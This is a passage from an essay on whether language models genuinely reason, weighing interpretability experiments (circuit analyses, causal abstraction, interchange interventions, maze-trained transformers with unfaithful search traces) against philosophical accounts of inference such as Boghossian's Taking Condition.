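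Suppose this model reads "If Maria sang, then Tom danced. Maria sang. Therefore,". Maria's name appeared twice, so the second circuit favours "Tom". The first circuit then adds "danced", because that word followed "Tom" earlier. The conclusion is valid, but neither circuit used the word "if". The table shows what the model would do with other pairs of premises.

| First premise | Second premise | Model's conclusion | Does it follow? |
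|---|---|---|---|
| If Maria sang, then Tom danced | Maria sang | Tom danced | Yes |
| Maria sang and Tom danced | Maria sang | Tom danced | Yes |
| Either Maria sang or Tom danced | Maria did not sing | Tom danced | Yes |
| If Maria sang, then Tom danced | Tom danced | Maria sang | No |
| Either Maria sang or Tom danced | Tom danced | Maria sang | No |

In the fourth case, the conclusion doesn't follow, because Tom might have danced anyway. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The two circuits reach the valid and invalid conclusions by the same steps, so someone who tested only the first three cases would have no reason to suspect them. Kim and colleagues' circuit looks like a combination of the two, since it copies the continuation of a repeated phrase and suppresses a repeated term, but it is somewhat more sophisticated because its output depends on whether the premises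 share a term.

The critics tested 13 base models (models that have had only pretraining) with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model 7,600 prompts like the first row and 7,600 like the fourth. Most models usually gave the conclusion that the two circuits would give, whether or not it was valid. One small Gemma 3 model gave it far less often on the invalid prompts, but the exceptions were mostly near misses, such as a wrong tense or a mixture of the two clauses, rather than outputs that drew no conclusion.

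This is good evidence that base models often ignore the difference between the two forms. It is weaker evidence about why they do so, because the critics didn't look for the two circuits inside the models. A model might have interpreted "if" as "if and only if", as people often do in conversation, and then reasoned correctly. The invalid prompts also end in "Therefore," although the premises support no interesting new conclusion, so a fallacy may be the most natural way to continue.

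A better test would change whether the conclusion follows while keeping the names the same. "Maria sang if Tom danced. Tom danced." implies that Maria sang, but "Maria sang only if Tom danced. Tom danced." does not. A researcher could patch the state that represents "only" from the second run into the first. If the model stopped concluding that Maria sang, its steps would depend on the logical relation between the clauses. If nothing changed, the repeated names would be the more likely reason for its conclusion.

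### Is a base model trying to be right?

The critics also argue more broadly that a base model isn't trying to be correct, because pretraining rewards plausible text, and much plausible text contains bad arguments. On this view, the model's valid conclusions are by-products and its invalid ones aren't reasoning errors. The critics think it fair to treat the outputs of instruction-trained models as attempts to answer correctly, because developers train these models on selected examples of correct answers. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, since pretraining data can include such examples too, but they hold that findings about mechanisms in base models may not carry over to instruction-trained ones.

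That warning is reasonable for GPT-2 Medium, a base model. Kim and colleagues found almost the same activation patterns in a version trained further on argumentative texts, but that training isn't the same as training a model to follow instructions.

The argument from training is less convincing as a general reason to deny that base models reason. It comes close to the redescription fallacy, since a training objective doesn't determine the method a model learns. Training for correctness doesn't guarantee a method that tracks validity either, because copying and name suppression would be rewarded on the first three rows of the table. The table gives a better reason, because it identifies a particular method and shows where that method departs from logic.

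### Truth values in four models

Research on propositional logic, the logic of connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", has examined somewhat larger models. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Luo and Dikkala (2025) trained a three-layer transformer only on synthetic logic problems and identified the circuits that solve them. The wider project also found attention heads in Mistral and Gemma models that locate the relevant rule, move information and select an answer, but it covered only chains of implications.

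*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and Pan, 2026) extended this to 11 kinds of logical rule. The first version, from January 2026, studied two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights, and a later version added Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt was "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not". The model had to answer True or False without writing out any steps. Here the answer is True because ¬B is true.

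In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, the MLPs mattered most at the facts in layers 0 to 8 and at the expression in layers 10 to 16. The final word, "is", mattered more in later layers. Patching showed that the decisive information moved in the same order, from the truth value in the facts to the closing bracket of the expression and then to "is". The models also kept using the facts in later layers, which Chen and colleagues call fact retrospection. This was more pronounced on the kinds of problem that were harder for them, with an average correlation of 0.45.

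Chen and colleagues sorted many of the attention heads into three roles: marking boundaries between clauses, gathering information within a clause, and retrieving truth values. When they removed the largest sets of heads from all three roles at once, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, close to guessing. Removing heads with none of these roles lowered accuracy much less in the Qwen3 models. The roles were less distinct in Llama and Mistral. Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever role they removed, and Mistral's fell sharply even when they removed heads with no assigned role.

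These results show a route from the facts to the answer, and that the answer depends on their content. They don't show how the models evaluate the expression, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified what the MLPs compute. Two variables have only four combinations of truth values, so a model could have memorised the answers for each familiar expression. Memorisation wouldn't rule out reasoning, since looking up the values of A and B and then consulting a truth table is a legitimate way to evaluate a sentence. But a memorised table would fail on an unfamiliar, more deeply nested expression, where a general procedure would still work.

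The list of rules can also mislead, because a correct answer to the example above is no evidence that the model applies De Morgan's law. The law is that "¬A or ¬B" is equivalent to "not both A and B", and a model can answer the example from the truth values alone, without using that equivalence.

Some of the two-step problems don't need two steps either. In one example, A is True, B is False, C is "A and B", D is True, and the model has to evaluate "C or D". Because D is True, the answer is True whatever C is. The other two examples printed in the first version have the same shortcut. Chen and colleagues varied the truth values, and the model does need C when D is False, so evidence for an intermediate step should come from those prompts.

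### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Philosophers who study inference ask what it requires beyond one thought causing another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and so concludes that the streets are wet. Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, notes that much of the debate among those three philosophers has focused on this condition.

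McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, explain how demanding the condition is. To meet it, a thinker must represent the premises as supporting the conclusion, not merely act as if they did. This representation must also help to explain why the thinker draws the conclusion, so it can't just be a by-product of drawing it.

To test both requirements, a researcher could look for a state that distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones across different names and connectives. If changing this state made a model withhold a conclusion it would otherwise draw, that would be evidence of something like taking. If the state appeared only after the model had settled on its conclusion, or affected only its answer to "Is this argument valid?", that would be evidence against it. The experiments on syllogisms and propositional logic didn't look for such a state.

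Drawing a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it would seem very odd. McHugh and Way discuss this oddness as a possible argument for the Taking Condition, but think that the irrationality of such an inference explains it just as well. The oddness still suggests a useful test. If a model completed the fourth argument in the table with "Maria sang" and then called the argument invalid when asked, whatever it uses to judge arguments would probably not be controlling the conclusions it draws.

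Boghossian would not count a machine as inferring even if it passed such tests. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) treats inference as something a thinker does and is responsible for doing well or badly. People hold a machine's designers or users responsible for its reasoning, not the machine itself, so this account excludes machines, along with animals and the human visual system. No discovery about a circuit could change this by itself. However, Boghossian also allows that a thinker may tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion, much as a person can follow the rules for unlocking a phone while thinking about something else. Interpretability researchers could look for a tacit state of this kind that guides a model's conclusions. Finding one might support the claim that the model meets this part of the account, but it would not settle whether the model is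 responsible for its reasoning.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Adding a premise that the other premises support the conclusion doesn't satisfy the Taking Condition, as Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not yet that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the first two statements are true, the third must be true. The Tortoise agrees and lets Achilles add this as a premise, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise, that the three accepted statements imply the conclusion, and so on without end.

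At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion without first adding another premise. The same applies to a network. A feature that represented the rule "if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true" would only be another input to later layers, and the weights would still have to act on it. Finding or failing to find such a feature therefore wouldn't settle whether the model follows the rule. Better evidence would come from changing the premises and checking whether the computation changes as the rule requires.

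Boghossian thinks the Taking Condition can survive the regress. A tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and this general intention controls each stroke without a further inference. Similarly, a thinker's grasp of what supports what could control a conclusion directly. Boghossian holds that in basic cases this grasp comes from intuition.

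McHugh and Way reply that it remains unclear what the taking does if it isn't an extra premise. They also worry that children and animals can reason without having the concept of support. Boghossian answers that children seem to understand "so" quite early, and probably grasp what it is for one thing to follow from another by age three or four. Others would give up the taking condition entirely. Wright (2012) does so because of the regress, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people gain by inference. If they are right, the absence of a "support" state in a network would be weak evidence about whether it infers.

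### A valid conclusion by the wrong route

Without the Taking Condition, something else has to distinguish inference from association. Boghossian imagines a depressed person who, whenever they think "I am having so much fun", then thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but the person hasn't inferred it.

This case shows that the working definition of reasoning is too loose. The depressive reaches a thought by a step that depends on the content of an earlier thought, which is all the definition requires. But the step doesn't track whether the second thought follows from the first. If someone reverses the premise that Ana is older than Ben, a reasoner's conclusion should change in the way the new premises require. No such pattern connects the depressive's thought about having fun with the thought about suffering in the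 world. The definition should therefore also require that the steps depend on the features of the information that bear on whether the conclusion follows.

Some of the experiments on Claude meet this stricter standard. When researchers replaced 42 with 63 before a model added 7, the answer 70 became more likely, as it should if the model still adds 7. The two circuits for copying and name suppression fail the standard because they would treat "if" and "only if" alike. GPT-2 Medium's syllogism circuit is an intermediate case. It responds to a shared middle term, which matters for validity, but there is little evidence that it responds properly to "all", "some" and "no".

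A conclusion can depend on its premises in the right pattern without being inferred from them. Suppose remembering last night's rain upsets someone so much that they knock over a glass, and the puddle makes them think the streets are wet. Their belief about the rain caused a conclusion that it supports, but not through an inference. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The equivalent in a network might be a premise whose vector happens to point partly towards the right answer. Researchers can check for that with the freezing test that Hanna and Ameisen used for "an accountant".

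### Rules, dispositions and changes of mind

John Broome gives a less demanding account, on which reasoning is following a rule. Following a rule largely consists of having the right disposition and the result seeming right to the reasoner. The disposition is fairly easy to investigate by testing whether a circuit makes the correct transition over a wide range of new premises. Evidence that its successes depended on repeated names would count against the disposition. It's less clear what internal evidence could show that a conclusion seems right to a network. A state that responded to a faulty step by causing the model to revise it might come closest. Kim and colleagues' "error correction" isn't an example, because it suppresses a repeated term whether or not the result follows.

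Gilbert Harman distinguishes an argument, which is a set of statements, from inference, which he calls reasoned change in view. Someone who believes that pilots are people and hears that all people are blond may sensibly reject the second claim instead of concluding that all pilots are blond. On this view, the influence of world knowledge isn't always a defect in reasoning, although it is one in Kim and colleagues' task, where the goal is only to determine what follows from the premises. A one-word prediction can't be evidence of inference in Harman's sense, because such evidence would have to show that new information changes what a model later treats as true.

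Some philosophers define inference in computational terms instead. Millière and Buckner describe Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular contents, such as completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", and computations that work the same way whatever the content. Name suppression would be the second kind, since it works for any two names, so independence from content isn't enough for logic. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require more for what they call a bare inferential transition: the representations must have a sentence-like structure, and the rule must be a logical one that tends to preserve truth. The two simple circuits fail because their rule leads from true premises to a false conclusion whenever Tom dances and Maria doesn't sing. Buckner's own "lower bound" for inference requires only general procedures that respond to the structure of what the system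 represents, even if that structure isn't sentence-like and the rules aren't strictly logical. GPT-2 Medium's circuit might meet this lower bound.

A small transformer trained to follow variables through computer programs comes closer to the stricter standard. In a program that sets a to 5, b to a and c to b, finding the value of c means tracing the chain back to 5. According to Millière and Buckner, Wu and colleagues used interventions to show that attention heads move information along such chains in the same way regardless of the variables and values. The network began with shallow heuristics and learned this general mechanism later in training. Millière and Buckner leave open whether it makes bare inferential transitions, since that depends on whether its representations have enough sentence-like structure and whether its operations are as robust as a built-in rule. So a transformer can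 learn a general procedure like this from examples, but this one was trained for the task, and models trained on ordinary text may not have learned it.

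## Can the same evidence fit a different algorithm?

When an intervention changes a model's answer in the way an algorithm predicts, the result is equally good evidence for any other algorithm that predicts the same change. How well an experiment supports a claim of reasoning therefore depends on which rival algorithms it could have ruled out. Causal abstraction, the formal theory behind many of these experiments, makes rivals easier to spot because it requires researchers to write the algorithm down.

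### Swapping values in an algorithm and in a network

A test of this kind starts with a candidate algorithm that has named variables. Researchers map each variable to some part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a direction. They take two inputs, called the base and the source, and run both the algorithm and the network on the base, with one variable set to the value it has for the source. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

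Suppose a small network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher suspects that it computes $a + b$, stores the result in some state and then adds $c$. The researcher runs the network on a base input of 2, 3, 4 and a source input of 5, 1, 8, then copies the state thought to hold $a + b$ from the source run into the base run. In the suspected algorithm, the same change replaces the stored 5 with 6, so the output goes from 9 to 10. If the network also outputs 10, its result matches the algorithm's.

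The state might instead hold $b + c$, with $a$ added afterwards, or it might already hold the whole sum. The table shows what each algorithm predicts for two different sources.

| What the state holds | Prediction with source 5, 1, 8 | Prediction with source 2, 6, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 10 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 11 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 14 | 12 |

The source 2, 6, 4 differs from the base only in its middle digit, and all three algorithms predict 12. A researcher who tested only pairs like this would get a perfect score for each algorithm, and couldn't tell whether the state held an intermediate sum or the finished answer. Random pairs distinguish the algorithms much better. If the network computes $a + b$ first, the $b + c$ algorithm would match it on only 6.7% of random pairs, and the whole-sum algorithm on 10%.

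Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same values as running the algorithm with the translated intervention.

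The hard part is finding the right translation. Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task from animal psychology, in which someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. For two different shapes followed by two identical faces, the answer is no. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Researchers who trained a network on this task couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the two checks. But the algorithm fit once they rotated the space of activations, so that a direction spread over many neurons could represent a variable.

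The researchers found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts the mapping by gradient descent until the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts. This method can find variables that no one would find by inspecting neurons, but it also means that researchers are training the mapping to make their hypothesis succeed.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for rival explanations of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Such a search is possible only in a tiny network. This one computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms do this. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if only the former is true. Another computes "A without B" and "B without A", and outputs 1 if either is true. When both inputs are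 1, the intermediate values are both 1 in the first algorithm and both 0 in the second.

The researchers found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could consistently interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be implemented. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 mappings. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

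These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. The researchers also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, which shows that the circuit could compute XOR but not that the network relies on it. When they trained one network to compute several logic gates, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

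But size doesn't obviously solve the problem. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models should show why it would, which seems fair.

### A mapping that supplies the missing step

A flexible mapping can make one algorithm look like another. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task with two pairs. It computes whether the shapes match, $d_1$, but it also computes the final answer, $d_2$, directly from all four objects. It outputs $d_2$ and never uses $d_1$.

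Suppose that in the base the shapes differ and the faces match, so $d_1 = 0$, $d_2 = 0$ and the answer is "no". Copying in $d_1 = 1$ from a source whose shapes match doesn't change the answer. We can also describe the same state by $d_1$ and a new variable $e$, which is 1 when $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. In the base, $e = 1$. If we copy in $d_1 = 1$ and leave $e$ at 1, then $d_2$ must equal $d_1$, so $d_2$ becomes 1 and the circuit answers "yes".

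The algorithm with two checks predicts exactly that. The swap seems to show that the circuit uses its check on the shapes, but the translation changed the answer by rewriting $d_2$.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a much more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. These include that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, by identifying the inputs from the states, working out what the algorithm would do, and choosing a state that produces that output.

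In practice, the mapping can fit even when the network can't do the task. The researchers tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With flexible mappings, untrained models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they hadn't learned to track who gave what to whom.

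However, a mapping trained on some names did badly when tested on others. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

### Patches that use an idle path

Restricting the mapping to directions in activation space rules out the trick with $e$, but not others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed when the patch has actually activated a dormant pathway. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a broader version of the problem in *Parasite Features*. They invented a rule that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule, so a test that found it in one would be wrong.

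A simplified version with two numbers shows how that can happen. Let $u$ be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Suppose the verb depends only on a second number, $v$, and is plural when $v$ is above 0.5. Every subject in the test is singular, so $v$ is always 0. A researcher patches along the diagonal, which means copying the sum $u + v$ from the source and keeping the difference $u - v$ from the base. The base is about a man, so its state $(u, v)$ is $(-1, 0)$ and its difference is −1. The source is about a woman, so its state is $(1, 0)$ and its sum is 1. The only state with that sum and difference is $(0, 1)$, so the verb becomes plural, although $v$ was 0 in both original runs.

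The researchers found a mapping of this kind in Pythia-1B. They then tested the more plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B carries a 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Simple rotations didn't reliably find a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping did, and the swaps then worked well.

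Yet removing the two dimensions that the mapping had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers could also connect the same carry signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than 10. They acknowledge that models can compensate for missing parts, and that Llama might represent a carry in some non-linear way. Still, a successful swap was not enough to show that Llama carries. The results also fit the earlier evidence that a closely related Llama model adds with a collection of heuristics rather than column by column.

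In reply to the 2023 result, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such patches aren't necessarily misleading, because a genuine representation can point partly in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. They also argued that the explanations still let people predict and control a model. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help much with a claim about reasoning, because the diagonal patch controls the verb perfectly even though gender plays no part in how the model normally produces it.

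The risk is greatest when researchers train a direction on the same kind of swap that is supposed to confirm it. The risk is lower with the Jacobian lens, because its directions come from unrelated passages and nobody adjusted them to change the model's answer from a spider's eight legs to an ant's six. Copying a whole vector between runs is safer in another way, since the network itself produced that vector, but the copy also transfers everything else the vector contains.

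### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs don't start from a hypothesis about the algorithm, so they might seem to avoid these problems. But they leave out a good deal of the computation. Barez and colleagues explain that the arrows describe a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoders stand in for the MLPs. A feature in one of these transcoders can write to several later layers. In simplified notation, the strength of the arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

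$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s \, v_t^{\top} J_\ell \, v_{s,\ell}$$

where $z_s$ is how active the source feature is, $v_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how that vector reaches the target, and $v_t$ is the direction to which the target responds. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is therefore strong if the Dallas feature is very active and what it writes points in the direction that activates the Texas feature.

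The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, and the features can't account for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, which could include an important step. More generally, Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the target behaviour. The other 20–40% could easily include a shortcut from the question to the answer.

The calculation also holds the attention patterns fixed. The circuit that predicts C after A B C A B depends on an attention head at the second B attending to the C. Because attention is fixed, a graph can show that information about C moved to that position, but not why the head attended to C. This omission is serious for arguments with several premises, because selecting the relevant premise may be most of the task, and attention may select it.

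Finally, each graph covers one prompt, and the researchers who drew graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These successes aren't a random sample of the model's computation and may come disproportionately from prompts with short, simple mechanisms, though the failures don't show that the model was doing something else on the other prompts.

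### Ruling out rivals

The simplest response is to restrict the mapping. Linear mappings are a natural choice because later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. In the experiments with Juana and Kristi, linear mappings fitted the largest model better as it learned the task, while the most flexible mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training. However, small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences in ways that no linear mapping can capture, and the false carry shows that linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that there is no principled way to balance a mapping's flexibility against its accuracy. An easy precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the untrained copy too, a good fit to the trained network is very little evidence that the trained network uses that algorithm.

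Geiger and colleagues put more weight on new inputs. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that fits it under some mapping, because someone with that mapping could use the algorithm to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Likewise, a mapping that captures how a network represents "same" should still work when the objects change, but there is no particular reason to expect a mapping fitted to one list of names to work on another.

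A good explanation should also predict mistakes. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to locate variables inside models, then used those variables to predict how well the models would do on altered tasks. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly speaking, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used. Such predictions are hard to match with a rival explanation fitted only to correct answers, because it doesn't indicate when the model will go wrong.

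Different methods can also check one another if they don't fail for the same reason. The swaps alone supported a carry in Llama, but ablation didn't. The researchers also moved prompts to many points in the two dimensions their mapping had found, and recorded what the model did at each. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the false carry, sums with and without a carry both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, and changing the answer required moving in a perpendicular direction.

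### Five dimensions of evaluation

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues propose that researchers grade every interpretability claim on five dimensions and report all five grades, not only the favorable ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Compare a graph's score for each feature with what happens when someone ablates it |
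| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Count the prompts on which changing the parts has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with other random seeds and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove the parts, then disable everything else, and also check unrelated behaviours |
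| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people understand the model? | Ask people to predict the model's answers with and without it |

Many experiments on reasoning have tested causal validity but provided little evidence about completeness or stability. Testing paraphrases is especially relevant to reasoning, because a model that uses unrelated circuits for two wordings of the same premise may have learned each wording separately. Human interpretability matters less here, since a model could reason in a way that people find very hard to follow.

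The scores need care. Barez and colleagues define how necessary a set of parts $S$ is by

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance without } S}{\text{normal performance}}$$

In the work on propositional logic, removing the main attention heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%, which gives a necessity score of only 0.46. But the answer was always True or False, so guessing would score about 50%. Removing the heads therefore eliminated about 95% of the model's accuracy above chance. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics could be reasonable and that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

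The framework mostly evaluates explanations one at a time, which is a bigger limitation for this question. In the XOR network, two incompatible algorithms both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and testing only one of them would not have revealed the other. A researcher claiming that a model follows a particular algorithm should also name the strongest competing algorithm and report a test for which the two predict different results.

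### When the surviving algorithms share a step

Several algorithms may still fit the evidence. The claim that the model reasons may still be justified, because it may not depend on which algorithm the model uses.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That is sensible for their purposes, but the algorithm's location matters little to whether a model reasons. If two analyses locate Texas in different sets of directions, both imply that the model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

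Different algorithms can also share the intermediate steps that matter. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it may have doubled 21 by a general rule or from memory, but either way 42 came from 21 and the answer came from 42. So the claim that Claude reached 49 through those steps holds in both cases. The XOR algorithms have different intermediate steps, because one uses "A or B" and the other uses "A without B". Evidence that fits both algorithms equally well shows that the output depends on both inputs, but it doesn't support any particular step from inputs to output.

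Even if every algorithm that still fits the evidence includes the same step, we can conclude that the answer depends on that step only if it affects the answer in each of them. Both circuits for the task with two pairs compute whether the shapes match, but only one uses the result, so the shared check doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

Accepting several explanations at once, as Williams and colleagues recommend when different models suit different aims, doesn't help either. Explanations that disagree about whether the answer depends on the language model's representation of Texas also predict different results from changing only that representation.

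The larger difficulty is that the algorithms that still fit the evidence are only the ones somebody has thought of. A list of explanations for two-hop recall might have contained only two-step algorithms until someone suggested that a model could add a direction for "capital" to one for "France". So when every algorithm that fits the evidence includes a certain step, that is convincing only if researchers have tried hard to invent an algorithm without the step, and have then tested inputs on which it would give a different answer.

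## Is calling the computation reasoning a form of anthropomorphism?

Suppose researchers have ruled out every rival explanation they can think of, and a model did reach 49 by way of 21 and 42. Someone could accept this and still object that "reasoning" describes people, so applying the word to a network is anthropomorphism. This objection covers three separate complaints. People who hear a human word may assume things about the model that nobody has shown. A researcher may name part of a network and then treat the name as an experimental finding. And a language model may be the wrong kind of thing to reason, whatever happens inside it.

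### What people expect from a "thinking trace"

Developers often call the chain of thought that a model writes before its answer a "reasoning trace" or "thinking". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that these names lead people to expect that the written steps are valid, that the answer follows from them, and that a longer text means more effort on a harder problem. These expectations are difficult to check in pages of rambling English, so their main evidence comes from mazes.

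Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a search algorithm called A* had solved it, and the correct path. A* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to that cell, and $h(n)$ is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cell and the goal. A cell five steps from the start, three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 12. The record lists every cell that A* considers and every cell it finishes with, so a program can check whether a model's own record is a legal run of A* that produces the path the model gives.

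The researchers also trained models on swapped records. Each maze still came with its correct path, but the record between the maze and the path described a search of a different maze. The table shows how often these models found a legal path to the goal.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Matching records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
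| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although none of their correct paths came with a valid record. The records still helped, since a model trained on the corridor mazes without records solved only 10% of them. Accuracy fell when only some of the records were swapped, and recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues attribute the benefit to a consistent format rather than a correct search.

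Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths didn't reliably fix the records either. For the model trained on matching records and random walls, it raised accuracy on the same kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor mazes, both figures rose. Record length also didn't reliably indicate effort. Models trained on complex mazes often produced extremely long records when only open space lay between the start and goal.

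This is strong evidence against reading a trace as an account of how the model found its answer. One illegal step makes a whole trace invalid, so the falling figures for the ordinary models may reflect many traces that were counted as invalid but are mostly right. But that can't explain the results for the swapped models, whose traces were about the wrong maze.

The swapped models solved most of the corridor mazes, so they must have worked out the path somehow. They could have computed it one move at a time as they wrote it, or while writing the irrelevant record. Larger models can do something like this second kind of computation. Dehaene and colleagues mention a test in which Claude had to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the Jacobian lens showed 9 and then 7. The maze experiments compare only what the models write, so they don't show where the computation happens.

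Kambhampati and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They object to treating the text as something a user can interpret, but explicitly exempt research into how the text helps the model. They also describe a practical harm. People who saw a trace or a summary of it became more willing to accept the answer, even when it was wrong.

They go further in discussing DeepSeek's R1, a model that sometimes writes "aha" as if it had just had an insight. They say that it has no internal state for the word to express, because the next forward pass differs from the last only by one extra token. The input does differ only by that token, but the pass that produced "aha" first computed many activations, and one of them could have represented an error in an earlier line. To find out, a researcher would have to look for such a state, remove it, and see whether both the "aha" and the correction disappeared.

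### A feature called "planning"

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott attacked programmers' habit of giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL and then assuming that the programs understood things and had goals. The programs would have run exactly the same way under any other names. McDermott advised calling such a part something like G0034 instead, and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented part of understanding.

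Interpretability researchers find features rather than write them, but somebody still has to name them. Suppose someone calls the "rabbit" feature that was active at the line break in Claude's couplet a "planning feature". The table shows what happens to some natural predictions if the feature is called F12 instead.

| Prediction | Does it survive as a claim about F12? |
|---|---|
| Suppressing it at the line break makes "habit" a more likely ending | Yes, Lindsey and colleagues observed this |
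| It affects words in the middle of the line | Yes, in a few examples |
| The model compared several endings before choosing one | No, two active features don't establish a comparison |
| The model will drop the word if no good line leads to it | No, and with "green" injected it sometimes kept the word and wrote a poor line |
| It will also be active when the model plans a journey | No, unless the journey involves rabbits |

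If "planning" means only that a state represents a later word and shapes the text before it, which is roughly Hanna and Ameisen's definition, then the surviving predictions are enough to justify the name. The other predictions come from what people do when they plan, and a reader who knows the feature only by its name can't tell the two kinds apart.

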